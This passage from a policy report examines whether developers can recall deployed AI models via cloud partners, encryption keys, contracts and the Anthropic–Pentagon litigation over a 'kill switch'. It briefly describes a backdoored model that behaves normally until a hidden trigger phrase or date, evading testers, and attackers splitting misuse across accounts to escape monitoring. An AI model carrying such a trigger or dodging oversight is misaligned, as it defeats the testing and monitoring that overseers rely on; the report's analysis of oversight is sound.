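| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Ask Amazon |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Directly |
| Google Cloud, Google managed | Google | Ask Google |
| Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Anthropic | Directly |
| Microsoft Foundry, either hosting option | Anthropic | Directly |

Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* lists all Fable and Mythos models as running only on Anthropic's infrastructure. The reason is probably technical or commercial, rather than a rule for keeping the strongest models under closer control, because Amazon itself runs Fable 5.2 on Bedrock.

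Anthropic recommends Bedrock to organisations that need certain US government security approvals or want only Amazon to process their data. Some of the customers with the strictest requirements therefore use copies over which Anthropic has the least direct control.

Claude Platform on AWS and Bedrock also have separate computing capacity, and Anthropic tells customers that they can switch between the two if one fails. This is useful in an ordinary outage but could undermine a recall. If Anthropic stopped its own copies of a model an hour before Amazon stopped the ones on Bedrock, customers' software might automatically send requests to Bedrock during that hour.

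### Seeing enough to know when to act

A developer also has to find out that something is wrong. Until June 2026, Anthropic did not see what customers asked Claude on Bedrock or how it answered. When Fable 5 launched on June 9, AWS told customers that they had to opt into a setting called "provider_data_share" before they could use the model. The setting allowed Amazon to share their prompts and the model's answers with Anthropic, which had demanded the change and required 30 days' retention and human review.

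Data is stored because some misuse is visible only across many requests. An attacker might divide the work of breaking into a network among several accounts, so that each request looks harmless. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that some attackers use credentials stolen from legitimate companies, and that this is hard to detect without watching for abnormal behaviour over time.

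Many customers objected. Writing for Securosis, the cloud security researcher Chris Farris argued that businesses had chosen Bedrock because it stood between them and the models' developers. Under the new rule, he wrote, Bedrock was "first-party Anthropic, with fewer features". Companies would have to amend their privacy contracts to add Anthropic as another handler of their data. He also worried that the US government could use the CLOUD Act, which covers data held by American companies, to obtain European customers' records.

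Farris also complained that anyone with the right key could turn on data sharing for a whole account, and that Amazon had given security teams no warning. Amazon said the shared data would leave its security boundary, which seemed to contradict Anthropic's statement that the data would stay in the customer's AWS environment. Farris thought both statements could be true if Anthropic's reviewers read the data where Amazon stored it.

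InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* quotes a German user who called the data-sharing requirement a "deal breaker". Another user had health data and a legally required privacy agreement with Amazon, but not with Anthropic. Microsoft restricted access to Fable 5 over the same policy, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*.

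These complaints led AWS to introduce a new setting when Fable 5.1 came out in September, though they don't refute Anthropic's reason for wanting the data. Under this setting, Amazon's own staff do the review and nothing goes to Anthropic. The same setting now applies to Fable 5, and AWS says that even customers who keep the old setting no longer share anything with a developer.

Anthropic also announced a replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it designed with more than 100 customers. A company can keep the records in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Automated systems look for signs of serious misuse and warn the company's staff, so nobody at Anthropic needs to read the records. Until the replacement is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models for internal work without any data retention. On Bedrock, this exemption runs until December 31, 2026. Anthropic's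 *Covered Models* says the company's real-time safety classifiers still apply and that it may withdraw the exemption, including in response to misuse.

The data retention rule is looser for OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock. Amazon keeps only traffic that a classifier flags, for up to 30 days, and eligible customers can ask it to keep nothing.

The new arrangement protects privacy better, but it may delay the discovery of a fault. A warning could alert a bank's staff to a stolen employee login, but they would be much less likely to notice that the attacker was also using a manufacturer's account. Wells Fargo says in Anthropic's announcement that Anthropic will operate the detection system, so Anthropic may still learn about patterns. It is unclear from the announcement whether that system can compare traffic from different customers.

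Anthropic can see more through Foundry. When its safety systems flag content on Microsoft's servers, the content stays there for Anthropic to review, while classifier scores and account identifiers go to Anthropic's systems. Some customers dislike this arrangement too. In July, InfoQ (2026) quoted a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, did not allow Claude to be used through Foundry because of how it handled data.

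Testing a model can reveal faults, as can monitoring its traffic. Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 jailbreak through testing. Tests can reveal a weakness before anyone exploits it, but a developer needs usage records to tell whether attackers have already exploited it.

### Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models

Microsoft has a multi-year licence to OpenAI's models, so its position differs from a reseller's. Under the companies' October 2025 agreement, it had rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. A separate right to OpenAI's confidential research methods was due to end in 2030, or earlier if an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence. The definition of those methods excluded model weights and the code for running models, which suggests that both fell under the longer right.

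Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement on April 27, 2026. According to *The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership* (Microsoft, 2026), Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud company. OpenAI's *NEXT PHASE OF MICROSOFT PARTNERSHIP* uses the same wording. None of the summary's five points covers what happens if OpenAI withdraws a model.

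Under that public wording, Microsoft would probably keep its rights to a model that OpenAI stopped offering, because the licence runs for a fixed term and no exception is stated for such models. In ordinary retirements, Microsoft already keeps some models longer than OpenAI does, such as GPT-4.1 for US government customers. But the public wording is only a summary, and the full agreement may contain important exceptions, such as a right for OpenAI to suspend a model for safety reasons.

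If it doesn't, Microsoft would decide whether to follow a recall. As a major shareholder in OpenAI, Microsoft would lose money if a faulty model badly damaged the company, and it would face complaints from its own customers. But since April it has not had to pay OpenAI a share of its revenue, so it has some reason to keep selling a popular model. Microsoft would probably cooperate over an obvious danger, but the two companies might well disagree about a less certain one.

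### A machine in the customer's building

Like Google, the American cloud company Cirrascale sells on-premises Gemini. It offers the model as a Dell-made appliance with eight Nvidia chips, according to *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026). Cirrascale says customers can connect the machine to a network or keep it fully air-gapped.

The customer then has physical possession of a machine containing the weights. Google's sealed virtual machines use confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory even while a program is using it. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* says this protects the model's weights and the customer's prompts. The protection covers the main processor and the graphics chips that do most of the calculation, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

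A typical system of this kind works as follows:

1. The developer delivers the weights in encrypted form, so a copied disk is useless without the key.
2. When the machine starts, its processor measures the software that is about to run and signs the result with a secret built into the chip. Engineers call this remote attestation.
3. A key service checks the signature and releases the decryption key only to software that the developer has approved.
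4. The approved software decrypts the weights inside protected memory, which even the machine's administrator cannot read.

Whoever runs the key service can therefore prevent the model from starting. If Google runs it, the customer needs Google's permission each time it restarts the model. If the customer runs it, Google can still limit which software receives the key, but the customer can start that software whenever it likes.

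Withholding the decryption key doesn't stop a model that is already running, because the machine has already decrypted the weights. According to the headline about the Cirrascale appliance, Gemini can "vanish when you pull the plug", which would make sense if the decrypted weights existed only in memory. That would protect them from a thief who carries the machine away, but a customer who wants to keep the model despite a recall could leave the machine on.

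A developer can solve this by making the model's permission to run expire. Suppose the software has to renew its key every 30 days. After the developer decides on a recall, the model will run for another 15 days on average, and never more than 30, even if the customer cuts the connection. In the earlier example with a three-month catch-up time and one month to notice the fault, a 15-day delay reduces the harm avoided from 18 units to 13.5. A one-day key would barely reduce the harm avoided, but any network failure lasting more than a day would disable the model, so a hospital might reasonably refuse to buy it.

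If the connection is cut, the model may keep running indefinitely, stop at the next restart or stop when its key expires, depending on the design. A cut connection also stops updates. SiliconANGLE describes Google's updates as "zero-touch", meaning that the customer's staff don't have to install them, but the updates still have to reach the machine.

An air-gapped machine cannot contact the developer to renew its licence. The developer can build in an expiry date, but has to choose it before anyone knows about a fault. If a licence lasts a year and someone finds a dangerous weakness after two months, the model can keep running for another ten. More frequent renewals would help. For example, an engineer could bring a new key on a physical device every three months. The customer would have to let the engineer in and accept that the system stops if nobody comes.

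Confidential computing makes copying a model much harder, but an owner with physical access to the hardware can spend months attacking it out of the developer's sight. Confidential computing also can't prevent a customer from using the model's answers to train another model.

Mistral, a French developer, and Cohere, a Canadian one, also sell models that customers run on their own servers. When a developer supplies weights as ordinary files, the customer can copy them immediately. An employee of a Mistral customer leaked a model. A licence may end the customer's right to use the files on a fixed date, but the files still work after that. The developer can make its own serving software check for a valid licence, but a customer with readable weights can usually run them with different software.

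### Clauses that machines can enforce and clauses that need a court

A contract for a copy that the developer doesn't operate needs to cover at least five matters. Technology can enforce parts of each.

| Clause | What technology can do | What depends on the other party or a court |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Refuse to renew a key on the customer's machine | A cloud partner has to stop copies it operates |
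| Mandatory update | Install fixes over a connection and make old versions expire | Air-gapped customers have to install fixes themselves |
| Return or destruction | Make encrypted copies useless by destroying every copy of the key | The customer has to delete any readable copies |
| Audit | Confirm which software a known machine is running | Inspectors need permission to search for other copies |
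| Reporting misuse | Send warnings to the developer automatically | A partner or customer has to report what it finds |

How much power a suspension clause gives Anthropic depends on its wording. A clause that requires Amazon to suspend a model only when a government orders it would give Anthropic little power of its own. A clause that applies whenever Anthropic reasonably believes a model is dangerous would give it more, though the two companies might still argue about what is reasonable. A clause that requires Amazon to act within four hours of any request from Anthropic, and leaves disputes until afterwards, would come closest to the control Anthropic has over its own servers.

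Customers have good reason to resist a clause that lets the developer suspend a model immediately. A bank that builds its fraud checks on a model wants some assurance that the developer will not switch it off over a commercial disagreement. The parties could compromise by limiting immediate suspension to serious safety or security problems and having an independent expert review any suspension within a few days.

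Courts are poorly suited to emergencies. A judge can order a company to stop using a model, but only after the developer has prepared a case, which the company may fight. In June Anthropic had to withdraw two models the same evening. Later compensation would not help people already harmed.

The threat of a lawsuit deters some parties more than others. Amazon is unlikely to break a clear obligation, because it has a reputation to protect and many other contracts that depend on trust. A small company in a country where the developer cannot easily sue might break one. With customers like that, a key that expires protects the developer much better than a promise to delete the files.

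The destruction clause is the hardest to verify. A developer can check that one machine has erased its key, but neither the developer nor a court can check for a copy that someone made earlier and hid. Encryption helps mainly because it can stop the customer from ever having a readable copy.

The standard terms that cloud companies offer customers are public, but their contracts with AI developers are mostly secret, including Anthropic's contracts with its cloud partners and the full agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. Contracts for on-premises models are usually private too. The companies have some legitimate reasons for this, since the contracts contain prices and security details. But a regulator could ask each developer in confidence who has to agree before every copy of a model can be shut down, and how many hours that would take.

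## The court record on Claude in classified military networks

In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon brought the terms for running a model on a customer's own systems before two federal courts. Anthropic had to explain what it could still do to Claude once the model was running on classified military networks, and the government had the chance to contradict it. To show that it posed no threat, Anthropic said it could do almost nothing, which also means that it could not recall a faulty model from those networks.

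### Two forbidden uses and two lawsuits

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic was the first leading AI developer to put its models on the US government's classified networks. Since March 2025, the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, Anthropic's set of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

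Anthropic's terms prohibited, among other uses, using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. On February 24, 2026, the head of the Pentagon, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The supply-chain risk label is meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems.

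Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. On March 3 Hegseth formally made the designation under two laws, and a different court reviews designations under each.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the government's actions in March. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on August 27, she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public statements, and she set aside one of the two designations. The other rests on a broader law from 2018, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review it. That court upheld that designation by two votes to one on September 25, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an article on a legal news site.

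On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse predicted on November 20 that the court probably would (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026)). Unless it does, the second designation keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon. Contractors may still use Claude in work for other customers.

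### Whether Anthropic could switch Claude off

The government's case came from Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who was also negotiating the contract. In a four-page memorandum dated March 2, he wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt someone had crossed its red lines. On March 17 he told the California court that the company's leaders were "reasonably likely" to do something like this before or during an operation.

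Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, replied three days later in a written declaration. "Anthropic does not maintain any back door or remote 'kill switch'," he wrote, according to the news report *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War*. He added that the company's staff could not log into a military system to change or disable a model, and could not see what military users typed. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in Washington on April 22, repeated these points and described a deployed model as "static", meaning that it does not change on its own and Anthropic cannot send changes to it.

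Michael's next declaration, on March 24, left out the claim about a shutdown during an operation and discussed only the danger of updates. Government lawyers later wrote that Anthropic's real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern" (DoW is the Department of War, the Pentagon's current name for itself). Judge Lin took this as a concession that the original fear had no basis.

| Question | The government | Anthropic | What became of the point |
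|---|---|---|---|
| Can Anthropic stop or alter a running model? | Likely to do so, in March; not its main worry, by the summer | No access and no back door | Undisputed in California that it cannot |
| Could it send in a harmful new version? | Yes, and the change might be hard to detect | The Pentagon and its cloud provider test and approve every version | The two courts reached opposite results under different laws |
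| Can its engineers reach a model after delivery? | Yes, those with security clearance | Only if the Pentagon admits and supervises them | Access depends on the Pentagon's permission |

The D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) of April 8 refused to suspend Anthropic's supply-risk designation and told both sides to explain how the company could affect its models before or after delivery. It also noted that the Pentagon relied on Anthropic for regular updates. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of its supplier might be reason enough for the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

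Those two judges formed the majority in September. They answered the kill switch point by saying that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Anthropic therefore lost in Washington, even though the majority did not find that it had a kill switch.

### How a new version gets onto the network

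A software company can usually correct a program by sending out a small patch. Ramasamy told the California court that Claude doesn't work like this, and that Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one completely. The new model then goes through these steps:

1. Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or to one of its main contractors.
2. The cloud provider and the Pentagon test its security and its behaviour. Testers give it prompts that resemble real military tasks and compare its answers with earlier results and with what people would answer.
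3. Anthropic responds to questions and requests from the testers, but it does not carry out or supervise the tests.
4. The government and its cloud provider, Amazon, approve the model, and it replaces the old one.

During the lawsuit, the Pentagon said that, as a further precaution, it was working with cloud companies to make sure Anthropic's leaders could not make "unilateral changes" to the systems in use. This is weak evidence against Ramasamy. Officials may have believed that Anthropic had a way to make such changes, but a customer in a bitter dispute would probably take this precaution anyway.

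Anthropic could not get around this process by changing a safety classifier, the way it did for Fable 5. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The company told the appeals court that it "cannot operate or access any classifiers" once a model is in military use.

### The same facts rule out a recall

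If Anthropic learned from its commercial customers that one version of Claude misjudged the reliability of translated documents, it could return everyone using its own servers to an earlier version, perhaps within a day. For the copy on a classified network, it would have to warn the Pentagon and wait for the Pentagon to act.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that someone notices the fault after one month and a replacement takes three months to test and approve. Military analysts would work with the faulty version for four months, compared with one month for customers on Anthropic's servers. The Pentagon could cut this to one month by switching the model off as soon as it learned of the fault, but its analysts would have no Claude for the next three months. Keeping an older, approved version ready would solve much of this problem if that version did not have the same fault.

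The fault would probably also take longer to notice. Public complaints alerted OpenAI to its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, but intelligence analysts can't post a strange answer online, and Anthropic can't see their prompts. Anthropic knows most about how the model was trained, while only the Pentagon can see how it behaves in use, so the two would have to share information, which the Pentagon may not be free to do.

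An ordinary hosted model is easier to fix, as an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) shows. In 2025 the agency was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic heard about the problem and worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work, without anyone having to take a new model into a closed network.

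Misuse is even harder for Anthropic to deal with than a defect. Its ban on the two uses is only a contract clause. Judge Lin found it undisputed that the company was "incapable of enforcing it technologically" and could not directly see what the Pentagon did with the model. Anthropic might therefore never find out if officials used Claude for mass surveillance.

The Pentagon has good reasons for wanting models that the developer can't disable remotely. Soldiers need to know that their software will work even if the developer disapproves of the operation. Enemies would also target a remote switch, which they could use to disable the system during a battle. A military customer will therefore tend to see the developer's ability to recall a model as a weakness, however good the developer's reasons for wanting it.

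The ruling in Washington may also make such a switch legally risky. The majority held that a company can be a supply-chain risk if it may manipulate a product to deny its function, and that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". A developer with a working recall switch on a military network would seem to fit that definition better than Anthropic did. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law required intentional and deceptive subversion. On her reading, a recall clause that both sides had openly agreed to should be safe.

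### What Anthropic could still do

A developer keeps some influence over a model after handing it over. Any caution that Anthropic trains into the weights goes into the network with them, so Claude may still refuse some requests there. But Anthropic has to decide on that caution before delivery and cannot add to it later without supplying a new model.

Refusing to supply new versions is the power that the appeals court took most seriously. It puts pressure on a customer that wants the latest model, but it doesn't fix a fault in the model the customer already has, and it keeps that faulty version in use for longer. The pressure is weaker when the customer can go elsewhere, and Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors.

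Anthropic could also stop answering the Pentagon's questions and withdraw any engineers working inside its systems. The old model would keep running without them, though problems might take longer to solve. The government may not accept even this limited step. Trump threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the transition away from Claude, and Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act. Anthropic had already offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

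If the Pentagon broke its contract, Anthropic could sue, but it would first have to learn of the breach. A developer that can't see how a customer uses its model has to ask, and in one case asking helped to damage the Pentagon's trust in Anthropic. According to media reports that Anthropic submitted to the appeals court, the company had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence contractor that hosts Claude on secure networks, about the role of Anthropic's technology in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to how the military had used its tools. Michael nevertheless cited the episode as a reason to doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working.

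The remaining option is for the customer to turn the model off, which works very well when the customer wants to. On the day of Trump's order, the Office of Personnel Management told staff that it had blocked Claude "effective immediately", and the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on an AI service it runs for federal agencies. Claude was gone from the Treasury's systems by the end of the following week.

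### Six months to replace one model

The Pentagon moved much more slowly. In early March, its chief information officer gave its branches up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, a period that would have ended in early September.

Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* estimates that the technical work of replacing Claude would take minutes, and quotes a source close to Palantir who said it was "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones". But the new model first has to pass security reviews, and staff have to disconnect Claude from each piece of software built around it. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office there "takes months and months and months".

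Kahn also worried about the people using the new model. They had spent months learning which of Claude's answers needed a second look, and a different model would make different mistakes. A sudden recall would carry the same risk if analysts had to switch to an unfamiliar model. At the time, she said, Claude worked more like a chatbot than an independent agent and was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon. A system that did more would presumably be harder to remove.

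The Pentagon had called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat", yet it planned to keep using Claude for up to half a year. Anthropic's lawyers argued in court that this ruled out any emergency. The plan may be only weak evidence that the Pentagon would be slow to give up a useful model over a developer's warning about a subtle fault, because Judge Lin concluded that the official reason for the designation was a pretext. If officials never really believed that Claude was dangerous, their plan to keep using it is little guide to how they would respond to a fault they took seriously.

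### OpenAI and other suppliers

According to Scientific American, OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility in its own deal for classified networks, but after a backlash from its staff and the public, it added surveillance limits like those Anthropic had wanted.

OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon reportedly included a "safety layer". Amodei called it "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked, though he was writing about a rival that had just won business from his company. The layer would give OpenAI some power of recall only if OpenAI's staff could change it after delivery. If the Pentagon installs it with the model and OpenAI's staff cannot access it, it is no more useful for a recall than the monitor on Claude Gov.

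Requiring a model to run only in the cloud would not guarantee that its developer could recall it. The Pentagon's copies of Claude already depended on a cloud provider, and Anthropic still could not access them. The requirement could, however, keep the weights off drones and other field equipment, where they would be harder to track and easier for an enemy to capture.

Google's air-gapped version of Gemini gives Google no more control, since the customer hosts and manages the whole system. Anthropic has also supplied models to the National Laboratories, which do government research, including work on nuclear weapons. The lawsuits dealt with the Pentagon's systems, so they do not establish who could withdraw a model from a laboratory.

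### How far to trust the filings

Anthropic had a reason to tell the courts that it was powerless, because it was accused of possible sabotage. A company accused of failing to stop misuse would have the opposite incentive and might make its controls sound stronger.

Still, the claim that Anthropic cannot reach a deployed model is well supported. The Pentagon and its contractors run the systems, so they were well placed to show that Ramasamy was wrong. They produced no evidence of a back door, and the government dropped the point while still fighting the rest of the case. It had also started checking its Anthropic software for malicious changes and never told the California court that it had found any. Its lawyers used Ramasamy's description of the Pentagon's testing in their own argument.

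"Undisputed" here means only that the government offered no evidence to the contrary. Judge Lin did not have experts examine the machines. She admitted Ramasamy's declaration partly as background on how the technology works, because the government's own file did not cover the subject, and said her conclusion did not depend on the declaration. The finding applies only to the arrangements the Pentagon had at the time, and a new contract could give Anthropic more or less access.

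There is much weaker evidence that the Pentagon's tests would catch a harmful update. Judge Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence that its tests were inadequate. The lack of such evidence was enough to decide a lawsuit in which the government had to justify its actions, but it does not show that the tests work. A developer could in principle train a model to behave normally until it encountered a particular phrase or date, and then fail. Testers who did not know the trigger could easily miss the flaw.

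A hidden trigger could shut down a model on a network its developer cannot reach, but planting one would be the sabotage the Pentagon accused Anthropic of. There is no evidence that Anthropic has done anything like this. The honest alternative would be to agree on an expiry date with the customer.

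## Governments that want frontier models under local control

The Pentagon does not want a supplier to be able to disable its AI in a crisis, and many governments outside the United States want the same protection from American companies and from Washington. They call this sovereign AI, meaning AI that no foreign state or company can switch off or alter. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, describes it as a once-niche concern that is now a widely shared priority. The case for it grew stronger in June 2026, when a single letter from the US government led to the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in every country overnight.

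### The reaction in Europe

The European Commission responded on June 14, two days after the order. Spokesperson Thomas Regnier accepted that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns but said emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (The Star, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*, 2026). He said the episode further illustrated why Europe needs to strengthen its technological sovereignty. Euronews (2026) reported that the Commission also thought existing EU laws on cybersecurity and AI could help it manage such risks on its own terms.

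The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, published *Dependence Day?* (2026) the next day. The note argues that the often-invoked threat of a "kill switch" had materialised. It gives two earlier examples of American companies cutting off foreign users. Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an order from President Trump, and Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, has lost access to American digital services since the US sanctioned him in 2025.

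Politicians drew similar lessons. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Bruno Retailleau, a candidate in France's 2027 presidential election, called the suspension a "wake-up call". Janas, in *Washington, Anthropic, and the AI kill switch*, noted that the Commission and Jordan Bardella, a far-right candidate in the same election, were in rare agreement. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5.

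The immediate damage was probably smaller than this suggests. Fable 5 had been public for three days, too short for a hospital to come to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models stayed online. The stronger worry is that a government could withdraw a model that hospitals had used for years.

Observers also disagreed about whether Washington had meant to hurt its allies. The French council thought the order deliberately targeted foreigners, partly to stop Chinese developers from using the models' answers to copy them. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, argued that the administration acted for domestic cybersecurity reasons and used export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice. In his view, allies were "mere collateral damage". The shutdown fits Leicht's account better, since American customers lost the models too. But when the government restored Mythos 5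 on June 26, it did so only for US organisations, so foreigners had to wait longer for that model.

European researchers shared the alarm but disagreed about what to do, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run its own capable models. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", after the aircraft maker that several European countries built up together to compete with American companies. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not match models like Mythos and should secure access through contracts instead. Sandra Wachter, also at Oxford, told Nolan that smaller, more efficient models might be enough, and questioned whether closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify the cost of a race.

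### What European buyers were doing

European companies had meanwhile kept buying American services. In May 2026 the French defence company Thales agreed with Google Cloud to provide a "sovereign cloud in Germany", and Telefónica signed a similar agreement for Spain, according to Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*. Both deals came before the suspension, so they show only what large European companies chose when a cut-off was still hypothetical.

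Weaker evidence from the following weeks supports the same conclusion. The German software company SAP wrote in June that fully local infrastructure "may be neither feasible nor desirable". Francesca Musiani, who studies digital sovereignty at France's national research centre, told Raconteur that most European businesses were putting performance and quick adoption first. Companies in finance and energy, and those with valuable trade secrets, tended to worry more.

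Some companies protect themselves by using several suppliers, since a company that can switch suppliers in a day loses little when one model disappears. Siemens uses American and European models as well as DeepSeek and Qwen from China, and Renault also combines models from all three regions. Ito (2026), in *Access not ownership key to AI sovereignty outside US*, similarly defines sovereignty as the ability to evaluate, select and combine many models.

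Governments have done more than companies to replace ordinary American software. Nolan reports that the European Parliament replaced Google's search engine with Qwant, a French one, and that Germany, France and the Netherlands removed Microsoft's products from some public systems. These changes are better evidence of intent than speeches, because the governments had to pay for them and retrain their staff. But search engines and office programs have adequate substitutes, so the same governments may not give up a frontier model that has none.

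### Seven ways to weaken a foreign switch

Governments can reduce a foreign developer's power of recall in several ways. The table lists them roughly by how much of that power they remove, starting with a promise of access and ending with training a model at home.

| Remedy | Example and its state | Who holds the weights | Who can stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access | "Trusted partner" tier that G7 allies reportedly proposed in 2026; no general US guarantee | Developer | Developer, or its government |
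| Local servers run by the developer | Stargate UAE, announced in May 2025 | Developer | Developer, or its government |
| Servers run by a local company | Thales and Google Cloud in Germany, agreed in May 2026 | Local company, if the deal includes models | Local company; perhaps the developer |
| Weights in escrow | No prominent example for a frontier model | A custodian, until release | Developer before release, customer after |
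| Licensed local weights | Mistral's on-premises models, on sale | Customer | Customer |
| Open-weight model | Poland's PLLuM, announced in February 2025 | Anyone | Each user, for their own copy |
| Domestic training | EU technology package, proposed in June 2026 | Domestic developer | Domestic developer, or its government |

**A guarantee of access** leaves the power to cut off a model where it is and tries to deter its use. Röttger wants Europe to tie access contracts to investment in data centres and back them with credible trade threats. The threats matter because a contract with a developer alone would not have helped in June. Anthropic objected to the order but obeyed it, and a contract with a European customer would not have allowed the company to ignore US law.

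The US government has shown little interest in guaranteeing other countries access to American models. Business Tech Navigator, a small trade site, reported that G7 allies proposed a special tier of access for trusted partners and that Washington preferred separate deals with each country. Lawfare notes that the White House science office has not guaranteed that access to the most advanced American AI would continue without interruption regardless of export licensing.

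The US government has a large programme for selling American AI abroad. It had received 78 applications from groups of companies by July 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), an analysis from the Berlin think tank GPPi, reports that former officials had expected far more. The Commerce Department named the first 33 groups on November 16 and now calls the scheme the American SI Exports Program, where "SI" stands for super intelligence. The chosen groups get faster export reviews and priority for federal financing, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026).

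Each of these packages covers every layer of the technology, from hardware to applications. Salesforce's package runs on US infrastructure and uses models from Salesforce and other companies. A foreign government that bought a full package would get help with financing and licences, but it would depend on American permission for more parts of its system. A second phase, due to open on November 30, lets companies apply to export only some layers, so a buyer could combine American chips with a model from elsewhere if the licence allowed it.

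**Putting the servers inside the country** still leaves the developer able to stop its models if it helps operate the site. OpenAI started its OpenAI for Countries programme in May 2025 to help governments build data centres at home. In the first project, Stargate UAE, the Emirati company G42 agreed to build a site in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and the American company Oracle would operate. On those terms, OpenAI could stop its models in Abu Dhabi much as it could in Texas, and a US order to OpenAI would apply in both places.

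The French council likewise says that hosting AI on French soil might give the government leverage in negotiations but "would not suffice" to prevent a shutdown of American services. A government could seize the building and its hardware, but it couldn't run the model if the weights were encrypted and the developer held the key. IFP's *America's AI Exports Program*, a set of proposals from an American think tank, recommends local servers and confidential computing to meet buyers' concerns about sovereignty. Confidential computing can keep a country's data private from the company that runs the servers, but it doesn't prevent the developer from shutting the model down.

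The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argued in April that sovereignty means "continuity under crisis" rather than control over where the machines are, and that American companies can offer more resilient services than most domestic suppliers. This is a good argument about power cuts and attacks on data centres, since a company with sites in many countries can move the work elsewhere. But a government order, such as the one Anthropic received in June, can stop all those sites at once, so the argument is weak in that case.

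**A local operator** can give a government more control over whether a model stays available. If Thales ran an American model on its own machines in Germany, someone in Germany would have to agree to switch it off, and the German government could order the company to keep it running. Thales's agreement with Google concerns a cloud service, so whether Thales could refuse to shut down a model depends on what the service includes and who controls the decryption keys and updates. The US government could also threaten the operator, because the June order covered transfers of the models abroad as well as exports from the United States.

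Many services sold as sovereign fall in this middle ground. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, found that the big American companies' versions often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence on them. Smaller suppliers mostly build on foreign technology too. Their buyers may get better privacy or more choice, but not control over withdrawal.

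**Weights in escrow** would stay with a neutral custodian, who would release them to the customer under agreed conditions. Businesses already use escrow for ordinary software, with the custodian handing over the source code if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. For a model, the developer would have to deposit every new version, and the customer would need enough chips to run it.

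The release conditions would be hard to set. If a contract had required release of the weights after 30 days without service, the customer would have received nothing during the June suspension, which lasted 18 days. If the contract had set 14 days, the custodian would have released Fable 5 on June 26, four days before the government lifted its order. Anthropic could then have repaired its own service, but it could not have taken back the customer's copy or made the customer install the new classifier.

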